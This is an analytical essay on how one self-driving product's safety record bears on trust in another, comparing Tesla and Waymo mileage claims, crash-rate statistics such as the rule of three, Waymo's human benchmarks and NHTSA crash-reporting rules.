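# How the record of one self-driving product affects trust in others

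## Self-driving products and the ways trust moves between them

Companies that build self-driving vehicles often offer the record of one product as a reason to trust another. On 3 September 2026, Tesla held an event in Austin, Texas, for the Cybercab, a two-door taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. There it announced that its Robotaxi fleet had driven more than a million miles without a safety monitor in the car (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Tesla had started that fleet in June 2025 with the Model Y, an ordinary family car (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*), so the Model Y, rather than the Cybercab, probably drove much of that distance.

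If the Cybercab runs nearly the same software as the Model Y, a million miles in one is a fair amount of evidence about the other, and it may be reasonable to extend trust between them. Most people have no way to check this, so they may extend their trust whether or not the record justifies it. People can trust a vehicle because of its familiar name even when it has little in common with its predecessor, and a company can lose riders after a rival's crash even though its own cars drive quite differently.

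### Driver assistance and driverless systems

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving the car does. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Tesla sells a Level 2 system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming—for Everyone Else* lists Mercedes-Benz and Ford among the other makers whose systems generally still need human oversight. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when signaled. At Level 4 the system is driverless, meaning the software does all the driving within set limits and no human has to stand ready. Level 5 would have no such limits.

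A system's operating limits matter as much as the number. These limits (engineers say "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it, and a company can change them. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, halted its freeway trips for more than two months in 2026 and resumed them at the end of July (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Driverless cars also still rely on remote staff. Waymo's staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about once every 200 miles.

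A self-driving system's level of automation affects who gets credit for its safe miles, but a higher level doesn't mean a better system. A Level 2 system may work on almost any road in a country, while a Level 4 system covers part of one city. When a supervised car travels a thousand miles without a crash, the software and the human share the credit, and nobody can tell how much each deserves without knowing how often the human stepped in.

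Tesla sells both driver-assistance software and robotaxi rides, and it has engineering and commercial reasons to make them sound alike. It can develop one set of software, sell it to drivers who supervise it, and remove the supervisor once it judges the software good enough. Kothari notes that the pay package Tesla's shareholders approved for Elon Musk in November 2025 sets targets of 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and a million robotaxis in operation. The word "robotaxi" also covers both supervised and driverless cars, since Tesla's first robotaxi rides had a human supervisor aboard. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London, argues that "self-driving" and "autonomous" cars are misnamed, because assumptions about social needs, solvable problems and economic opportunities shape them as they shape other technologies. He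 uses the case of a Tesla that crashed in 2016 while running Autopilot, a driver-assistance product.

Tesla's mileage figures have the same problem with vocabulary. On 2 December 2026 the company claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether the count included supervised rides, or road tests from before the paid service began. If all of the roughly nine million miles since the September event were driverless, each car would have averaged about 77 miles a day, based on an outside tracker's estimate of 1,300 cars in the current fleet. The fleet was presumably smaller in September, so the true average would be higher, but a taxi could easily drive that far. The claim could therefore mean ten million driverless miles or a good deal fewer.

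### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, or 13 metropolitan areas according to Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Both totals include San Diego and Tampa, where Waymo admitted riders gradually until it opened the service to everyone on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026). Later that month it began adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Waymo does not publish its fleet size. Bloomberg estimates, as cited by Herger, that it has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles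 and 500 in Phoenix, and the figures for the ten largest areas add up to at least 3,600. The cars had driven over 200 million miles by August, and in September they completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone, about 357,000 a week. Tesla has about 1,300 cars, some supervised and some not, mostly in Texas and Florida. Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide had also put driverless cars into public service by the end of 2025.

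### What people trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or company when its failure could harm them. It differs from use. A passenger with no other way home may take a robotaxi without trusting it much, and many people who would trust one have never had the chance to ride in one.

Trust transfer happens when trust in one product, company or technology raises or lowers trust in another. Spillover is the measured effect of an event involving one product on attitudes to another product, or on how people and institutions treat it. Measuring it requires comparing, for example, the attitudes to Waymo of people who have heard of a Tesla crash with those of similar people who have not. Without the second group, a fall in support might just reflect a trend that was already under way. If a city delays one company's permit because of another company's crash, that is also spillover,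 even if nobody's trust has changed.

People may have several things in mind when they trust or distrust a self-driving vehicle. Waung and colleagues (2021) asked about three: the vehicle's technical capabilities, the companies that make it and the regulators that oversee it. Surveys do not always show what people mean. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026), for instance, left it unclear whether Los Angeles residents who doubted that robotaxis were safe from accidents distrusted the technology or other drivers.

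People also judge these objects on different grounds. The risk researcher Michael Siegrist pointed out in 2019 that a washing machine may break down but cannot deceive anyone, because it has no intentions. On that view, a machine can only be competent or incompetent, while a company can also be honest or dishonest. Ordinary people don't seem to make this distinction so strictly. In a 2020 online survey of 1,691 Americans, respondents were more willing to ride in an automated vehicle the more skilled they thought the car was, the better they thought its "intentions" were, and the more competent they thought its maker was. Their opinion of the maker's intentions made no separate difference.

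An experiment by the same researchers, with about 940 participants, complicates that last result. Each participant read a message that described either the car or the company as caring and open, or as neither. The favourable messages raised support for automated vehicles by a quarter of a point on a six-point scale, and the researchers detected no difference between praise for the car and praise for the company. Praise for a manufacturer therefore improved opinion of the technology in general. The effect was small, and the participants were mostly young, left-leaning people reacting to invented messages, so the experiment shows that this kind of transfer can happen but gives little evidence of how strong it is outside the experiment.

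Trust in a car's driving and trust in its maker can change separately. If Tesla's ten million miles turned out to include many supervised ones, the cars would drive exactly as well as before, but people might reasonably believe the company less the next time it published a number. Trust in the regulator is different again, because it lets someone with no opinion about the software get in on the strength of the state's permission. The value of that permission has changed. The sociologist Noortje Marres observes in *Beyond the Lab* that companies once developed technologies in-house, where their safety and quality could be assessed before release, and that this no longer necessarily happens.

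### Four routes

Trust can pass from one company's self-driving car to another's. A passenger who has taken a dozen uneventful Waymo rides may get into a Tesla more readily, having learned that a car can drive itself, and a bad crash by one company's car can reduce trust in the other's. This can happen even if the products have nothing in common except being self-driving cars. Waymo and Tesla develop their software separately, and *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes Tesla as betting that its end-to-end approach, in which a network learns to drive from examples, will let it expand faster than Waymo.

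Trust can also pass between products under an umbrella brand, where one company name appears on several different products. Tesla puts its name on driver assistance, robotaxis and a humanoid robot called Optimus. A shared name means a shared owner and perhaps shared habits of testing and candour, but not necessarily shared technology.

A claim that two products share technology is a statement about engineering, so it can be false. Paxton makes this kind of argument as an outsider. He treats Autopilot's use in many countries as some evidence that Tesla's robotaxis can spread quickly, and adds that Wayve, another company with a learning-focused approach, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. Wayve isn't part of Tesla, so that comparison relies on the companies' similar methods. Autopilot's wide use is decent evidence that the software can handle many kinds of road, but because a human supervises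 it, this is weak evidence that it can do so when nobody is there to catch its mistakes. The evidence supports Paxton's point about the speed of expansion better than it would support a claim about safety.

The last way trust moves between products is through a regulator's file on the company. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving under its Standing General Order. California's Public Utilities Commission collects quarterly data from robotaxi operators on rides, miles, collisions and remote-assistance stops. In August 2026, as Hubbard notes, the commission let Waymo expand its service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and start service in Sacramento and San Diego. A company's file carries over from one application to the next, so a bad entry about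 one product can slow the approval of another even if the public never hears of it.

These routes overlap. At the Cybercab event, Tesla's name and the suggestion of shared software both influenced trust, and few people watching would have tried to separate their effects.

### Displays and experiments

A fleet on public roads is also a kind of demonstration, and sociologists have thought about why demonstrations convince people. Their standard case is a train crash staged in Britain in July 1984. The Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail, drove a diesel train at 100 miles an hour into one of its fuel containers, or flasks. According to Discover magazine, it did so because the public was concerned about the shipments. The flask stayed intact, and millions saw the crash on television. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if people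 were not convinced by this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything" (quoted in Collins and Pinch, *Crash!*, 2002).

Harry Collins, who co-wrote that chapter, had argued in 1988 that the crash was more a display of virtuosity than an experiment. People running an experiment do not know the result in advance, and specialists can dispute what it means. The organisers of a display already know the result because they have done the tests, made the judgements and had the failed rehearsals in private, and the audience sees only the finished performance. The science site IFLScience similarly says that the 1984 crash taught little that conventional tests could not have, and that its purpose was public demonstration.

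In Collins's account, a display persuades because viewers generalize from a single case. They watch one flask survive one train crash and conclude that flasks survive accidents. Trevor Pinch wrote in 1993 that the audience must accept that the demonstration resembles the real thing in every way that matters, and that the demonstrator chooses which ways matter. In the train crash, someone also chose the flask, the train and the angle.

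A second crash from the same year went differently. American aviation and space officials flew an unmanned Boeing 720 into the ground to show that a fuel additive would prevent a fireball, but the plane came down off target and burned. What they had planned as something close to a display turned into an experiment, and as usual with experiments, people argued about what the result meant.

A deployment-scale demonstration, meaning evidence from a fleet in ordinary public use, falls between the two. The traffic is unscripted, and over tens of millions of miles things happen that the company did not foresee, often in front of bystanders who can film them. But the company chooses the streets, the hours, the number of cars and usually the figures it announces, and it may choose them for reasons other than finding out where the software fails. For example, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi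 geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla drew its Houston service area in the shape of a rocket and had 34 cars to cover it.

The balance also depends on how much of the fleet's driving one looks at. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact however minor, over 33.3 million miles, or one per 166,000 miles. The average ride with a passenger aboard was 4.25 miles, so there was about one collision for every 39,000 rides' worth of driving. Before any given passenger gets in, Waymo can therefore predict an uneventful trip with great confidence. The ride may be very convincing to the passenger, but it provides almost no evidence about crash rates. Only the total over millions of miles could differ much from what the company expects, and passengers don't see that total unless someone publishes it.

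Pedestrians become part of street trials of self-driving cars without asking to, whether or not they ever book a ride. Marres (2020), in *Co-existence or displacement*, studied trials in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry. Open-road testing was supposed to teach cars to fit in with the life around them, but Marres found that repeated testing undid that promise. *Rejecting acceptance* objects to the assumption that people who learn about self-driving vehicles will come to accept and then adopt them, partly because it treats the public as users rather than citizens. In Waymo's latest Californian figures, 47.9 per cent of the miles were driven without a rider in the car.

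## What a fleet's safety record can show about another vehicle

A safety record with no crashes is the easiest to interpret. A fleet that has injured no one could still have a true injury rate well above zero, because even a fairly dangerous car will usually drive a short distance without hurting anybody. The record is strong evidence only against injury rates high enough to make a clean record over the distance driven surprising.

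### The rule of three

Let r be the true rate of events per mile and n the number of miles. If events happen independently and the rate stays steady, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This comes from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. By convention, statisticians treat an outcome as surprising when its chance falls below 5 per cent. A clean record reaches that point when

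e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet's true event rate were above 3/n per mile, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of driving n miles without an event. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. It limits how high the rate can plausibly be but doesn't estimate the rate itself, which may be far lower. The rule only works if whoever uses it decides beforehand what counts as an event and then counts every one.

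### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On 22 July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Three divided by 380,000 is 7.9 per million miles, or one event per 127,000 miles.

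Waymo puts the human benchmark for Austin at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla's record of no injury crashes in 380,000 miles was compatible with a rate more than twice that. Ordinary Austin drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 29 per cent of the time. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy offered the record as proof that a car can drive safely with cameras alone, without lidar, the laser sensors that Waymo uses to measure distance. That claim may be true, but 380,000 miles were far too few to show it.

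The upper bound also depends on the incidents Elluswamy left out as not notable. He said that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". Alvarez (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* that federal filings for mid-June to mid-July list two crashes of unsupervised Teslas in Texas. Both fit that description, since a human driver hit the Tesla while it was stationary and had no passengers. Counting those two raises the upper bound to about 17 crashes per million miles.

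An analysis of the software's mistakes could reasonably leave out crashes in which someone hits a stopped self-driving car. The human crash figure used for comparison would then have to leave them out too, since police crash data include drivers who were hit while stopped. Where and how a car stops can also affect how often other people run into it.

Electrek compared Tesla's claim about unsupervised miles with at least 17 incidents in government documents as of May. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the incidents came from the whole Robotaxi network, including cars with a safety monitor aboard. They therefore don't contradict Tesla's claim.

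Tesla's October claim is easier to check. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-generated brief, gives the main figures from the company's first robotaxi safety report. By 18 October the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometres, about 3.1 million miles, with no injuries and no airbag deployments. Based on police data on human drivers, nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments would have been expected over that distance. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.97 injury crashes per million miles for the fleet, compared with about 2.9 for human drivers. If Tesla's counts are complete, its unsupervised cars had by then shown a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers, which the July figure could not establish. For airbag deployments the gap is much smaller, 0.97 against 1.3.

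### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

The rule also works in reverse, to find how many clean miles a fleet needs. The best-known version is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. They used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its own rate was no higher. Their method came from reliability engineering, and the safety engineer Peter Ladkin remarked in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that some of the list's members had been doing such calculations for decades.

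The required mileage rises as the fatality rate for human driving falls. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025, which raises the requirement from about 250 million miles to 272 million. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02, which makes it 294 million. The full-year rate may be slightly higher, as it was in 2025.

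Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2026 fatality rate, the requirement is 294 million miles if nobody has died in a crash involving its cars, and about 465 million if one person has. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives Waymo's second-quarter average as 3.9 million driverless miles a week, so the fleet probably passed 294 million in August.

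Showing that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers takes far longer than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20 per cent below the human one would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and more than 11 billion to have an 80 per cent chance. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take around 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Waymo would take about 56 years at its recent pace. Larger improvements need fewer miles to detect, and improvements in injury rates can be detected much sooner because injuries are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimated that detecting a 20 per cent improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, which Waymo has passed.

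A new vehicle starts with no miles on its safety record, which is much of the reason companies want to count an older product's miles toward it.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file under the Standing General Order. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash records and state mileage data from the same areas, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

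| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Fewer crashes than benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The serious-injury result looks the most impressive, but it is based on the fewest events. A 95 per cent reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that about 58 were expected and three occurred. Waymo calculates 95 per cent intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of three. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is therefore probably between 85 and 99 per cent, which is still very large. The reduction has also stayed large as mileage has grown. It was 92 per cent at 170 million miles, according to Hawkins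 (2026) in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, and 94 per cent at 220 million, according to Quartz (2026).

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 per cent fewer involving pedestrians, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. The 88 front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

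Waymo's own researchers wrote the papers behind the method, and peer-reviewed journals have published them. The company also publishes its mileage, the ID number of each crash report and the benchmark rates, so an outsider can redo the calculation. It is harder to check whether Waymo chose the right benchmark.

### Arguments about the benchmark

A badly chosen benchmark can make a fleet look much safer or more dangerous than it is. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis, based on 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 paid miles. That was about four times the human rate by Tesla's own metric and worse by NHTSA's. But a separate article in Fortune (2026) noted that the crashes included a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour. Human drivers seldom report such crashes to the police, and NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent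 of property-damage crashes go unreported. The mileage also left out driving without a paying passenger, which would inflate the crash rate, but a human monitor was there to prevent some crashes, which would lower it.

Waymo's injury crash rate of 0.67 per million miles is far below its human benchmark of 3.77, but only slightly below Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 0.77. The two human rates measure different things. Kalra and Paddock's rate counts reported injuries to people on all American roads, including freeways. Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles in injury crashes on city streets and adds an allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's choices are mostly better for judging a city taxi. Counting vehicles matters because a fleet records a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved, while a typical crash involves nearly two vehicles. Nationally there are 1.9 police-reported crashes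 per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet with the lower number makes it look almost twice as bad as it is.

The allowance for unreported injuries is easier to question. Waymo assumes that police miss 32 per cent of injury crashes, which raises the human benchmark by nearly half. That figure is a national estimate and may not fit Waymo's cities. Without the allowance, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag comparison uses no such allowance and still shows an 82 per cent reduction, so the allowance explains only part of Waymo's advantage.

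Some critics object that "human drivers" includes drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. Both points are fair, but they matter more to a city official than to a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi, who would want to know how it compares with careful driving. The closest evidence is a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, the robotaxis had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This comparison excludes old cars with poor safety equipment, but it still includes drunk drivers.

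Waymo's cars often drive empty, which reduces the number of people a crash can injure. Waymo points out that its injury counts include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The airbag results are about as good as the injury results, so empty cars probably explain little of Waymo's lower injury rate.

Hawkins also reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. One gap is in the serious-injury data, because Waymo relies on police reports that it has to request, and marks a crash "unknown" if it can't get one in time. With only three recorded, a few missing cases would change the rate noticeably, but with three more the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

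Waymo admits most of the remaining limits. Its benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its five cities get little snow. The fleet has not driven enough miles to support statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Analysts cited by Quartz also point out that the fleet drives only on urban roads that the company mapped in advance. These limits do not undermine the result for the roads where Waymo drove, but they matter a good deal when applying it elsewhere.

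### Counting one vehicle's miles toward another

Waymo pools all its driverless miles since 2020, across every software and hardware release. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part to analyse, and that vehicle-safety researchers routinely pool even different manufacturers' products. These are good reasons to pool when measuring what Waymo's cars have done to date, but using the total to judge how safe the latest release is assumes that miles driven by older releases count as much as its own.

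Statisticians have a way to count them in part. Suppose vehicle A has a long record and vehicle B a short one. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1, multiply A's events and A's miles by it, and add them to B's:

events counted = B's events + w × A's events + a small starting amount

miles counted = B's miles + w × A's miles

A power prior raises the probability of A's data to the power w, the weight given to A's record, before combining it with B's data. With a weight of 0.1, ten million of A's miles count as one million, and five of its crashes count as half a crash. Dividing the combined crashes by the combined miles gives an estimate of B's crash rate. A gamma distribution based on those two totals describes the remaining uncertainty in the rate and gives its upper bound.

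In an invented example, A has had 5 events in 10 million miles and B has had none in 0.38 million miles, the distance in Tesla's July claim. The starting amount is half an event, a common choice when little is known beforehand. The last column shows the result if B reaches 3.1 million miles without an event.

| Weight on A's record | Events counted | Million miles counted | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Upper bound once B has 3.1 million miles |
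|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 10.38 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.38 | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 5.1 | 0.62 |

Without A's record, the bound for B is 5.1, compared with 7.9 under the rule of three. It is lower because the calculation starts with half an event, which slightly favours low rates. Starting with one whole event would give exactly 7.9.

When B has driven 0.38 million miles, the bound depends almost entirely on w, the weight given to A's record. If a regulator required a bound below 2 events per million miles, B would pass only if w were about an eighth or more. B has too little data to show what the weight should be, so the choice has to be justified on engineering grounds. By 3.1 million miles the choice of weight makes little difference, and A's record even makes B look slightly worse, because A has had crashes and B hasn't. An older product's record therefore has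 the most influence just after a new one launches, when there is too little data to check whether it applies.

### What should lower the weight

New software is the most obvious reason to give a past record less weight. The weight might be near 1 after a small update to a well-tested system, but very low after the driving system is rewritten, even if it keeps its name. Waymo approves a new release by testing each candidate configuration against set criteria, not by relying on past miles, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works. If the process has been reliable, that is a reason to trust the next release, but it is evidence more about the company's methods than about the new software.

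A fleet's safety record should also count for less when the other vehicle uses different sensors. Waymo's record shows little about whether a car can detect a pedestrian at night using only cameras. Likewise, if a company removes sensors from its next model, its earlier miles become weaker evidence about that model's safety.

Wider operating limits matter because roads differ so much. Among the cities where Waymo operates, its benchmark for human drivers ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate varies less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and its advantage over the benchmark ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. Highways, snow and small towns would probably change these figures further. A product's mix of roads can also shift without any announcement. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become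 Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from the critical newsletter Motorhead, found that city driving grew from 36 to 42 per cent of the miles in Tesla's safety reports on its driver assistance between November 2025 and October 2026. Motorhead attributes part of a fall in miles between crashes to harder city driving. Even last year's record for the same software may deserve less weight if people now use it on different streets.

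Removing a human supervisor calls for the largest discount, and a discount alone may not be enough. Suppose A's five events happened with a supervisor aboard who prevented nine crashes out of every ten. The software alone would then have had about 50, or 5 per million miles. If B is the same car without the supervisor, a weight of 0.1 still gives an upper bound of 2.2 per million miles, less than half the true rate. Lowering w reduces the influence of A's record, but any remaining influence still makes the estimate too low. Correcting this would require knowing what would have happened each time the supervisor stepped in if they had not.

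Remote staff also complicate the count. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) describes two low-speed Tesla crashes in Austin that happened while a remote operator was driving. In the July 2025 crash, an operator took over a stuck car and drove it up a curb and into a metal fence. That crash is no evidence of how well the software steers, though the software did need help. If B will use the same remote staff, the crash should get the same weight as A's miles. If B will operate without them, the crash is little evidence of B's crash rate, and so are the miles on which remote help prevented a crash.

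## What companies disclose and how disclosure affects trust

To decide how much an earlier product's record should count toward a new one, an outsider needs to know which software the car was running, whether it was inside its operating limits, and whether a human was helping. The company knows all of this, but outsiders have to rely on what the law requires it to report and what it chooses to publish.

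### Crash reports to the federal government

The main American rule is NHTSA's Standing General Order. IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by insurers, described it in April as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named companies, which numbered 106 in May 2026. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The report is due within five days of the company first hearing of the crash, including from a news story or lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts.

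Companies must report more kinds of crashes for systems at Level 3 and above. They must report a crash within five days if a vehicle has to be towed away. Crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage go into a monthly report, as do crashes with less damage if the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

The amendment that took effect in June 2025 loosened the rules. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report tow-aways involving driver assistance and every driverless crash, however slight. NHTSA says in its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that its staff often took several days to follow up anyway, and that the changes cut the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, called the programme vital but objected that the new version exempted some crashes and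 did little about companies that underreport. In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the order for three more years. Most of the 14 comments it received supported the order but proposed changes, and NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was.

NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page that companies need not report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so the crash counts can't be turned into crash rates. This limits the data more than any of the amendments to the order. The counts also depend on how much each company knows. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data to it learns of an airbag deployment almost at once, while one whose cars don't may never hear of it unless the owner complains, and will look safer as a result. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*,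 reports that about 85 per cent of the driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, come from Tesla. Lambert accepts that Tesla's systems probably drive more miles than anyone else's, so the share alone doesn't show that they are more dangerous.

### What companies may black out

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider would need roughly these facts to judge whether a crash in one product is relevant to another. If the company files the request properly, NHTSA must treat the information as confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

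Lambert found that Tesla blacks out the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its driver-assistance reports. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of theirs.

Text missing from Tesla's crash reports can hide how a crash happened, as it did for two fatal crashes in October 2025. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles, matched Tesla's reports to crashes in the local news. In each case, one in Florida and one in Arizona, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane. Other vehicles hit it and the driver died. Tesla reported that driver assistance had been engaged.

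The software may have stopped the car for no good reason, which would be a serious defect. It may also have done what Tesla designed it to do. According to *Article 39*, a set of studies Tesla prepared for European approval, the company's current system slows the car to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings, so a driver who had fallen asleep or become ill might have ended up stationary in a lane. In that case, the stop would be the result of a questionable safety feature. Tesla may know which explanation is right, but nobody can tell from the public version of the reports.

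### California's rules

California requires driverless operators to disclose more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, has long required a report within ten days of any collision that causes injury, death or property damage. The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, collects the quarterly figures on how often Waymo's staff help its cars.

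A remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi that crashed in Houston, the third such crash to become public. Electrek (2026) pointed out in July that Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over. Three crashes would be alarming if operators had taken over a hundred times, but not if they had taken over a hundred thousand times. As of May 2026, Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area ran under a permit that chauffeurs typically use, which requires a human driver, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) reprinted. California's figures on driverless services therefore don't cover it.

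### What Waymo and Tesla choose to publish

Waymo publishes far more than the law requires, enough for an outsider to redo its comparison with human drivers. Tesla publishes headline results for its driver assistance. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the February 2026 results as 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one per 5.3 million miles. Electrek gives Tesla's figure for the average American driver as one per 660,000 miles, which makes the supervised Tesla look eight times safer.

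| Published figures | Miles | What counts as a crash | Comparison group | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety data | 271.3 million driverless, to June 2026 | Any reported injury; airbag deployment in any vehicle; serious injury or death | Human drivers on surface streets in the same cities | Mostly: crash IDs, mileage and benchmark rates are public |
| Waymo's reports to California | 33.3 million, third quarter of 2026 | Any contact, however minor | None | Mostly: the state publishes them |
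| Tesla's driver-assistance statistics | About 4.4 billion supervised, to February 2026 | Major collisions, with the system on in the last five seconds | Average US driver; Teslas that people drive manually | No: Tesla keeps the crash data |
| Tesla's European submission | 1.9 billion supervised in 2025, North America | Major and minor collisions | Manually driven Teslas, by type of road | Partly: it gives miles and ratios but not individual crashes |
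| Tesla's first robotaxi report | About 3.1 million unsupervised, to October 2026 | Injuries; airbag deployments | Human drivers, from police data | Partly: NHTSA publishes crash reports, but the mileage is Tesla's own |
| NHTSA's crash reports | Not collected | Death, hospital treatment, airbag and other triggers | None | Yes, apart from blacked-out fields |

Waymo's and Tesla's crash figures can't be ranked against each other because they were recorded under different conditions. Waymo's 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, or one every 3.4 million miles, is for city streets with nobody at the wheel. In Tesla's European submission, 63 per cent of the miles were on highways, and a human was there to catch the software's mistakes. A reader who overlooked these differences would conclude from the figures that a supervised Tesla is safer than a driverless Waymo.

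### The 2026 dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla's executives have used the safety figures to sell the product. In July 2025 the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car "being 10x safer" would increase sales, and the chair of the board repeated the claim at the shareholder meeting in November. Musk showed shareholders a slide with the claim of 85 per cent fewer crashes and said Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while the car drove.

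On 28 May 2026 Reuters published interviews with a former self-driving engineer and nine former Tesla data labellers, the workers who mark up video to train the software. The labellers described clips in which cars failed to stop for school buses, did not pull over for emergency vehicles, or hit animals without braking. Two recalled videos of near-misses with children. Seven said they would not trust the software to drive them.

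These accounts are good evidence that such failures happened, but only weak evidence of how often. The labellers saw the clips that managers assigned them, and some teams existed to study failures. People who watch near-misses all day will probably overestimate how common they are. The reporters did not see the videos.

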